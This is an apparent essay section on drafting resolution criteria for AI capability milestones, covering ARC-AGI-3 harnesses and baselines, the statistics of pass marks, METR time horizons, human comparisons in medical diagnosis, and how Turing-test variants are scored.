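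People who got stuck on a level don't count towards its baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (about 42%) finished the game. In sp80, only 2 of 12 players finished all six levels, so the baseline for the last level comes from those two, and a system that matches the slower of them scores 100% on that level. This selection is strongest on the late levels, which also carry the most weight.

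The median finisher is therefore a better player than the median participant, so the 96% probably understates Astra's lead over ordinary people. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, and *momom2's Shortform* puts the human average between 40% and 80%. Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness may be above an average person's score, though it comes from a different set of games.

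Some of the non-finishers may have given up. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, and the testers asked people to wrap up only after 20 minutes. More patient players might have finished more games, so the 42% measures motivation as well as ability.

### How "scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would resolve

By November 2026, two more models had scores in both harnesses. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives those for Claude Fable 5.2.

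| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7%: no | 99.9%: yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3%: no | 100%: yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79%: no | 97.7%: yes |

All three models pass in one harness and fail in the other. Fable 5.2 also scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness but lower in the adapter, so even a question about which model scores higher needs to name the harness.

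A resolver who looked up the official results would probably say yes without noticing the problem. ARC Prize lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming a harness, in the same column as the older GPT-5.6's 7.78%, which came from the official harness. A resolver who checked the launch paper would find that the official leaderboard was not supposed to use a harness, and might say no.

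After the launch, in April 2026, ARC Prize also changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player, because luck was affecting the scores. Scores rose by only about half a point, but a change that small could decide a close question. In the 90% example, a system that finishes every level can take only about 5% more actions than the baseline.

The criteria also need to name the set of games. The launch paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the launch paper's description.

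### Tools and preparation

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote programs to plan routes, handle combat and predict where the guards would move. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

Banning tools is right for a comparison with unaided people, but it would be odd for a milestone about work, since accountants, for example, use spreadsheets in their jobs. Internet access is riskier than other tools because a system may find the answers online, and its searches may reveal the questions. ARC Prize turns off web search to avoid revealing its questions. A good default is to list the permitted tools and exclude everything else.

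Preparation for a particular test can matter even more than tools. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a hand-built harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Prompts can have a similar effect on other tests. For example, a chatbot told to adopt a persona becomes harder to tell from a person.

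A ban on code and prompts written for the test is enforceable if the developer publishes the code and prompts it used. A ban on training for the test is much harder to enforce, because outsiders rarely see the training data, though they sometimes find hints. On an earlier ARC test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the numbering wasn't in the prompt. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and that the model's gains on a private puzzle benchmark were narrower. This evidence is suggestive, but there are innocent explanations. Question writers do better to use unpublished tasks, preferably written after the model's release, than to ban training they can't inspect.

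### Time and money

Without a cost limit, a system can pass even if running it costs far more than anyone would pay for the result. Marcus and Brundage's limit of about $1 million per task excludes only extreme spending. A tight limit is a better test of whether the ability is practical, but it becomes outdated quickly as prices fall.

Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Astra was therefore about 20 to 25 times as expensive, but most of the human fee pays for a person's time. ARC Prize also estimated the cost of the electricity a brain would use, at less than a tenth of a cent per game. A criterion such as "at human cost" has to specify whether the comparison is with the fee or the electricity.

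A written limit also helps only if the testers keep to it. The policy on ARC Prize's site in November capped each run at $10,000, but the cheapest of Astra's twelve runs cost $17,332. If a question required a score "under ARC Prize's official testing policy", the resolver would have to choose between the written policy and ARC Prize's actual practice.

Time limits matter most when the task continues while the system thinks. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based, so a system isn't penalized for thinking slowly, whereas Astra had to pause the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to think. If people have to do the task in real time, the criteria should specify whether the system may pause it.

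### What people may do

People can help a system before, during and after a test. Every system needs some help beforehand, because somebody has to build it and describe the task. For this earlier help, the resolution criteria only need to require the same set-up for all the tasks.

Help during the test is harder to judge. Allowing it makes sense when the question is how useful the system is, since most people who work with AI check and correct its work. For a claim about autonomy, the simplest rule is that staff may only restart the system after a technical fault. Softer limits such as "minor guidance" can lead to arguments like the one over how much Alpöge contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he produced with Claude.

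After the runs, people can still help by choosing which attempt to show. If a system succeeds one time in ten, 20 runs give about an 88% chance of at least one success. There is little reason to forbid this selection where a computer can check the answer, as with formal proofs, because the system could do it itself. But if picking the best attempt takes taste, the person is supplying part of the ability, and the criteria should require the developer to announce each attempt in advance.

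### A specification to copy

This version uses the Standard harness with a $50,000 budget, which is just enough to cover every run in Astra's table. It sets no limit on training data, because nobody outside the company could check whether one was followed.

> This question resolves yes if, by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027, ARC Prize publishes a score of at least 90% on the ARC-AGI-3 semi-private set for a run that meets all of the following conditions. Otherwise it resolves no. The run must use one model version, with the same settings for every game, and that version must be on sale to the public when ARC Prize publishes the score. The run must use ARC Prize's Standard harness, as published on 1 December 2026, with no code execution, web search or other internet access. Any training data is allowed, but the run may not use prompts, notes or code written for ARC-AGI-3, except those in the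 harness. The full run may cost at most $50,000 at the developer's list prices, and the model may take at most five times the human baseline of actions on each level. Staff may start the run and restart it after a technical fault, but they may not give hints or change moves. Only the first complete run at each reasoning setting counts, and one passing run is enough. The score must use the formula and human baselines in force on 1 December 2026. If ARC Prize changes them, only scores under the old rules count.

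## Setting the pass mark: number of trials, error rates and human comparison

After specifying the system and its tools, a drafter still has to turn words like "reliably", "without errors" and "as well as a person" into numbers. "Reliably" becomes a success rate and "without errors" becomes a very low error rate, and both need enough trials to support them. "As well as a person" needs a human baseline.

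### What a clean run proves

Litt and Davis's mathematics test requires 20 successes out of 20. If the trials are independent, a system that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing (0.95^20), and one that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance.

Judges have to work backwards from 20 clean results to how high the true failure rate, f, could be. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which all 20 trials would succeed only 5% of the time, and to rule out anything higher at "95% confidence". Solving (1 − f)^20 = 0.05 gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, which is high for anything people would call reliable.

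For n clean trials, the equation is (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It takes about 300 clean trials (299 by the exact formula) to show a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%.

A strict test also fails many good systems. The table gives the chance of passing under four rules.

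| Rule | Fails 10% of the time | Fails 5% | Fails 1% | Fails 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 out of 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| At least 19 out of 20 | 39% | 74% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 299 out of 299 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| At least 472 out of 473 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | 92% |

The last two rules are equally likely to reject a system that fails 1% of the time. But the 299-trial test has a 26% chance of rejecting a system that fails once in a thousand trials, while the longer test has only an 8% chance. If the extra 174 trials are easy to run, it is worth adding them and allowing one failure. Allowing a failure without adding trials is a worse choice, because it doubles the 95% system's chance of passing.

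All these figures assume one attempt at the test. If a developer may take the 20-trial test three times and report the best result, a system that succeeds on 95% of trials has a 74% chance of a perfect score, up from 36%. Some bets deliberately allow such selection, including one on image generators that required only one good picture out of ten.

They also assume that the trials are independent, which is often wrong. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each model six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a system always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the others. If the judges pick one task at random and run it 20 times, the system has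 a 95% chance of a perfect score, not the 36% that independence would imply. Testing a claim about a whole class of tasks therefore requires 20 different tasks, though repeats are fine for a claim about a single task.

### Why METR uses 50%

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, uses a 50% success rate, much lower than most people would call reliable. METR times human experts on each task, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed.

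In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and they estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The main argument for 50% is that it is easier to measure. METR explains that a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks would also distort it, since even a perfect system can't score 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible. METR does publish an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% one. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*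 gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The newer model's horizon was therefore more than twice as long at 50% but almost the same at 80%.

The curve explains how this can happen. It sets the odds of success at (H/t)^b, where H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and b is the steepness of the curve. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). The figures above imply a b of about 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had the flatter curve, so its success rate changed less with task length. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 30 seconds, but that number is unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

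### How an 80% requirement changes the answer

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, December 2025) gave a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would succeed at least 50% of the time on software tasks that take people at least 8 hours. The November figure of 27 hours exceeds that threshold, so the prediction resolves as yes.

The question would still be open if the required success rate were 80% instead of 50%. If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours had the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as GPT-5 or Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be between 2.5 and 5 hours. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites extrapolations from a general index of AI capabilities that imply an 80% horizon of almost 9 hours for OpenAI's models. The answer would be no under the first estimate and narrowly yes under the second.

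The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the pass percentage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam estimates from such data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. He concludes that the METR chart is badly misleading about real work. But part of the gap comes from how people measure the hours. METR's times are for a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer, and Naam accepts that a specialist who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

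Even METR's own measure has wide error bars on long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A bet that the horizon is at least 8 hours would win on the central estimate, but the interval extends below 8, so the criteria should say whether the estimate or the interval decides the result. They should also name the set of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

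For useful work, the success rate a drafter should require depends on how hard the result is to check. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking an AI's attempt takes c hours, and the person has to do the whole task whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, trying it first takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average, which is less than T when p is greater than c/T. For a four-hour programming task with a 15-minute check, the AI saves time at any success rate above about 6%, so a 50% pass mark is well above what is needed. If the check takes three hours, the AI needs to succeed more than 75% of the time. If nobody will check the result, the pass mark should depend on how much harm an error would do, and it will usually be far higher than 80%.

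### Which people, and with what help

A drafter who sets the pass mark at "better than a doctor" instead of a percentage has to say which doctor. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of physicians. In each simulated case, the system started from the patient's first complaint, asked questions, ordered tests and then gave a diagnosis.

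On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and generalist physicians 36%. On 325 more typical cases from emergency departments, the scores were 80% and 47%. The gap shrank from 47 points to 33, mainly because the physicians did better. Journals tend to publish rare and puzzling cases, so a comparison on those cases alone exaggerates the AI's advantage in ordinary practice.

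The doctors' score also depended on what they could look up. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that they scored 36% with textbooks and internet search but only 22% without them. MAI-DxO was therefore 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with references and 3.7 times as accurate as doctors without them, and Microsoft's announcement could truthfully give either figure. In an earlier version of the test, 21 physicians averaged 20%, according to Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026). The score with references is the better baseline because real doctors can look things up.

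Real doctors can also ask a colleague. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that the physicians in the study worked alone, and that hospitals would normally send the hard cases to specialists or teams, none of whom took part. The study is strong evidence that the AI diagnoses these cases better than a lone generalist with a library, but it leaves open whether the AI is better than the doctors who would actually handle them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* adds that a simulation can't reproduce the personal side of bedside care.

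A difference of 47 points on 304 cases can't be luck, but smaller differences can. Punto Informatico reports that GPT-5 with only a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right, and that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, added about four points, or some 13 cases. If the two set-ups disagreed on just 13 cases and MAI-DxO was right on all of them, the gain is very unlikely to be chance. If MAI-DxO was right on 40 cases that GPT-5 got wrong, and wrong on 27 that GPT-5 got right, the net gain is the same but could easily be chance. A bet that one system will "beat" another should therefore require a minimum margin or state that the higher raw score wins.

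METR's baseline raises similar questions. Its testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so, as with ARC-AGI-3, people who failed don't count. Pay can also affect the times, because someone on a flat hourly rate has no reason to hurry. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, the testers earned extra for speed or success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, still objects that they were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. That is a serious problem for anyone who reads the chart as "AI against the average programmer", but it matters less when comparing two models, since both face the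 same human times.

Poor baselines are common. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and machines. They published a checklist for designing, running and reporting such baselines. For a bet or a forecast, the drafter should at least write down who the people are, how many take part, what they may use, how long they have and what they earn. For example:

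> The system must correctly diagnose a larger share of 300 unpublished cases than the average of 30 practising specialists in internal medicine. Each specialist works alone on 30 of the cases, so that three see each case. They have up to 45 minutes per case and may search the internet but not use AI. Each earns $150 an hour, plus $50 for every correct diagnosis.

This needs up to 675 hours of specialist time, and paying for those hours would cost about $100,000. If every specialist did all 300 cases, that cost would rise to about $1 million. Human comparisons on long tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million.

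A cheaper alternative is to use an employer's existing standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group she writes for. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Testing against such a standard comes closer to answering what an employer wants to know than a comparison with strangers does, but another employer might set a different standard.

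### Numbers in everyday tasks

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* shows how hard it is to pick good numbers. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven AI advances would happen by the start of 2026. One reader took the bet for $500. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

One of the seven was a robot that could wash dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet. The robot had to take less than 120% of the average human time, which the criteria took from a time study in a blog post. Using a human average made sense because the bet was about matching people, and anyone could look up the figure. The extra 20% was a judgement call, but a sensible one, since it kept a robot from failing for being a few seconds slow.

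The robot also needed an error rate below 1% across full loading-and-unloading tests, where an error meant anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish. The bettors gave no reason for choosing 1%. For a household that runs its dishwasher every day, it would mean up to three or four such errors a year, and people would disagree about whether that is acceptable. As evidence, a video or report had to give malfunction rates and allow a reader to work out the time for at least 10 dishes. The criteria set no minimum number of tests, although by the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% would take about 300 error-free tests.

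Barnett later reviewed the numbers himself and criticised most of them. He remembered wanting Tesla's self-driving system to match human drivers, and had settled on fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles without calculating the human rate. He then realised that most people drive much further than that in their lives. The rule of three also applies to distances, so showing that a system meets this pass mark would take about 300,000 miles without a major mistake.

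Barnett chose a pass mark of 90% for MATH, a set of competition problems, because the benchmark had a reputation for difficulty. When he finally downloaded the problems, he judged about 80% of them to be routine. The bet also required more than 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each question has four options, so a system that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score about 80%. Barnett had thought that guessing would earn 20% rather than 25%. He still suspected he had been right about the dishwasher, the only task whose pass mark he had tied to a published human time.

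Ren and Khoja's more recent forecast concerns the touch-move rule in chess, under which a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it if it has a legal move. They gave a 40% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could judge very reliably from video whether a player had broken the rule. The system should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. Critics must also have had ample opportunity to look for real games it gets wrong.

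The forecast's main standard is reliability comparable to that of a careful person who knows the rules. This is a good standard because it is what a tournament would want from an electronic arbiter. The 1% and 90% thresholds are less well founded. They only put numbers on the words "very rarely" and "generally", and aren't based on how often human arbiters err. It is also unclear what the 1% is a percentage of. Critics looking for mistakes will collect the hardest videos they can find, so a system might miss 10% of the violations in their collection but far fewer than 1% in ordinary games. A fair test of the 1% would need videos of about 300 blatant violations, not chosen for difficulty.

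The criteria set no numerical limit on false accusations, which could be the bigger problem. Suppose one move in 2,000 breaks the rule, and the system catches every violation but also flags 1% of legal moves. In 10,000 moves it would catch all 5 violations and wrongly accuse players about 100 times. It would meet the 1% limit on missed violations, and only the general comparison with a careful person would stop it from passing. The forecasters could have replaced both percentages by showing the same videos to, say, ten qualified arbiters and requiring the system to make no more errors of either kind than the median arbiter.

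## Worked example: passing as human in conversation

To test the milestone "pass as human in conversation", judges chat with a machine and with other people, who serve as the baseline. The machine's score depends on how many judges mistake it for a person. Researchers have run many versions of this test, usually called the "Turing test", and the results range from a clear fail to a clear pass. Much of that variation comes from details that the milestone's wording leaves open.

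### What Turing fixed and what he left open

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

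This specifies that the conversation is in text, that the interrogator compares two parties directly, and that there is a human baseline. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in using the baseline to score the test, so the machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than against the man.

Turing didn't specify the length of the game, the number of interrogators or the reward for a right answer. Many later testers took a time limit from another passage, where he predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast for about 2000, not a pass mark. In 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed, so he can't have thought that fooling 30% of people for five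 minutes was enough to pass. That year he also changed the format to a jury that questions one contestant at a time, and he wanted jurors who weren't experts on machines.

### The Eugene Goostman claim

The forecast became a pass mark in June 2014, when the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) credited a chatbot called Eugene Goostman with the first pass. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and, according to Slate (2014), convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats that it was human. Popular Science's *Did A Chatbot Really Pass The Turing Test?* pointed out that the organisers had based their winning condition on Turing's prediction, taken somewhat out of context.

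Even by that standard, the program only narrowly passed. It would have failed if two of the ten judges it fooled had decided differently. A program that fools a quarter of judges on average would fool at least 10 out of 30 about 20% of the time.

Critics rejected the claim within days, one of them in the blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). Copeland objected that the organisers had mistaken a prediction for a scoring rule. The distinction matters because two-thirds of the judges spotted the program, whereas only 43% of interrogators answered correctly when Temtsin and colleagues later ran the man-and-woman game.

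The other complaint was that Eugene posed as a boy writing in a second language. HuffPost's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough* quoted Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's creators, as saying that Eugene's age "makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". When a judge asked a 2012 version what film it had last seen at the cinema, it changed the subject to the judge's profession, and the judge still took it for a person. The wording "pass as human" allows such a persona, since a child writing in a second language is human. A drafter who means a fluent adult should require the machine to present itself as one.

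### The Kurzweil–Kapor rules

A much stricter test already existed. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against him. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil had looked at Goostman and found it lacking. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

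- A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, in person or through a stand-in, and those two members choose the third.
- The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine to seem human. The judges must not know the foils.
- Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial.
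- The machine and the foils may invent life stories.
- Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine. The machine passes the "human determination test" if at least two of the three judges label it human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The machine passes the "rank order test" if its median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.
- The machine has to pass both tests before the end of 2029.

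A generous judge could label all four candidates human, which would give the machine a vote without showing that it was convincing. The ranking is a useful safeguard against this because it forces the judge to compare them. To account for technology that might exist by 2029, the definitions also prohibit foils from using computers or neural implants to boost their intelligence, and the machine from containing biological neurons.

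A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how to combine their results. The machine might need to pass one trial, most of them or all of them. The choice makes a big difference because each trial has only three judges.

Suppose a machine fools each judge 30% of the time, independently. The chance that it fools exactly two of three is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%, and the chance that it fools all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. It therefore passes the human determination test about 22% of the time. Its chance of passing at least once in three trials is 1 − 0.784³, or about 52%, even though each judge correctly identifies it as a machine 70% of the time.

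The table compares it with a perfect imitator. If judges know that one of the four candidates is a machine but can only guess which, each will label the imitator human 75% of the time.

| Rule for combining three trials | Machine that fools 30% of judges | Perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Pass any one trial | 52% | over 99% |
| Pass two of three | 12% | 93% |
| Pass all three | 1% | 60% |
| Fool six of the nine judges overall | 3% | 83% |

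These figures leave out the rank order test, which would lower all of them. Even a perfect imitator would pass it only somewhat more than half the time, because chance would decide the order of four equally convincing candidates. The table also assumes new judges for each trial, which the rules don't clearly require.

Repeated sessions widen the gap. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, may have to hold two sessions before the final one in 2029 if somebody requests and pays for them. The three sessions would include nine trials in total, and if one pass is enough, the weak machine has an 89% chance of passing at least once.

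Pooling the judges' votes, as in the last row, is a good fix. The weak machine almost never passes, and the perfect one still passes most of the time. The committee can adopt such a rule because the bettors left the detailed procedures to it, and it should do so before the first trial. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to forecasters on Metaculus, and 525 of them gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance, which is partly a forecast of what the committee will decide.

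### Five minutes with a person and a machine

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the most careful large test so far. Jones and Bergen released their first results in 2025, and *PNAS* published the full paper in May 2026.

Each interrogator used a split screen to chat for up to five minutes with two "witnesses", one human and one machine, then chose which was the human. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

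Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with each of two prompts. The short one told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The longer one added a persona: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included GPT-4o with the short prompt and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

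The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine over the person. If they were only guessing, it would be 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
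| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, so the question "can GPT-4.5 pass?" can't be answered until someone specifies the prompt. Jones and Bergen argue that prompting doesn't undermine the result, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind. They are right if the claim is about what the technology can do, but if it is about autonomy, it matters that people wrote the persona and chose it as the best of five prompts in an earlier trial.

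The direct comparison with a person also matters because judges in a one-to-one test can only compare the machine with their idea of a human, and they sometimes take real people for machines. Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people for people only 67% of the time. GPT-4 passed a 50% mark but fell 13 points short of the human baseline. A similar problem arises with Human or Not?, an online game of two-minute chats that drew over 1.5 million users in a month. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players facing a bot were right 60% of the time, so the bots fooled 40%. That rate was high enough to pass at Reading in 2014 but would miss a 50% mark.

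### Why ELIZA was there

A machine passes a Turing test when the experiment finds no difference between it and a human, whereas most tests try to detect a difference. Statisticians call this confirming a null result, and the problem is that a bad experiment can also find no difference. If the interrogators had been bored and clicked at random, every machine would have scored about 50% and passed.

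ELIZA was the check against this. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they were paying attention and the format let them tell people from at least a crude machine. Carelessness doesn't explain all of the wrong choices in the other 23%, because some interrogators chose ELIZA when it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

But this check doesn't show that the study was large enough to detect subtler differences. Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes if its score isn't significantly below 50%, meaning that luck could explain any shortfall. Among the undergraduates, LLaMa with the persona passed with 49 wins in 108 games (45%), a result also consistent with a true score as low as about 36%. GPT-4.5 with the short prompt even passed among the Prolific workers, with 32 wins in 76 games, though it clearly failed among the undergraduates. This kind of rule is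 easier to pass with fewer games, which gives developers a reason to run small tests.

A better rule would require evidence that judges are right less than a set percentage of the time, such as 60%. If judges are guessing, about 150 games would give an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, an anonymous proposal, also suggests including some all-human panels and counting how often judges "detect" an AI in them.

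GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on any of this, because 73% is significantly above 50% in both groups. But the result makes the word "indistinguishable" hard to apply. Interrogators would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed all their verdicts, so there was a difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, and they misinterpreted it. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, and that one person may seem more human than another. That is reasonable, but a drafter still has to choose a threshold. GPT-4.5 passes if the criterion is "at least 50%", but fails if it is "between 45% and 55%", because interrogators judged it human too often.

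### More time

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations that lasted exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 over the real person as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Temtsin and colleagues had set no time limit and got the opposite result. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. The model failed by both the 50% mark and Turing's own baseline, the man-and-woman game, in which only 16 of 37 interrogators correctly identified the man.

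The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that machines pass short tests and fail long ones. The New Zealand interrogators had unlimited time but took about 14 minutes on average, slightly less than in Jones and Bergen's longer test, and the length of a game didn't predict whether they were right. The model and the prompt are more likely explanations for the different results. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and its prompt asked for formal language in answers of up to two sentences, along with frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd combination for a student chatting online.

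A newer model has since passed without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026, in sessions of 30 to 100 minutes. They had predicted that it would fail, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Leaving out the undecided judges, the sample is too small to rule out a true accuracy of nearly 70%. The sessions were also less demanding than their length suggests, because each participant was answering someone else's questions at the same time and the median judge asked only five.

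Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona prompt, using the description of the experiment that the participants got. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen had suggested that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. The Finnish result suggests that at least one newer model can do both, though the researchers also told it to match the length of the human's answers, which removed a possible clue.

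### Expert judges

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) uses the strictest version of the test in circulation. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human foils have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that everyone makes a good-faith effort to expose the machine. The median forecast for the first pass was May 2029.

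The pass mark is looser than the conditions. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the foils. With five foils, 20% is one person, so the AI passes if half the judges pick one of the five people as most likely to be the machine. The other half can all pick the AI, although random guessing would pick it only one time in six. With one foil, half the judges must rate the AI as more human than that person, which is Jones and Bergen's 50% mark. The criteria allow either number of foils, so an organiser can make the test much easier by adding foils.

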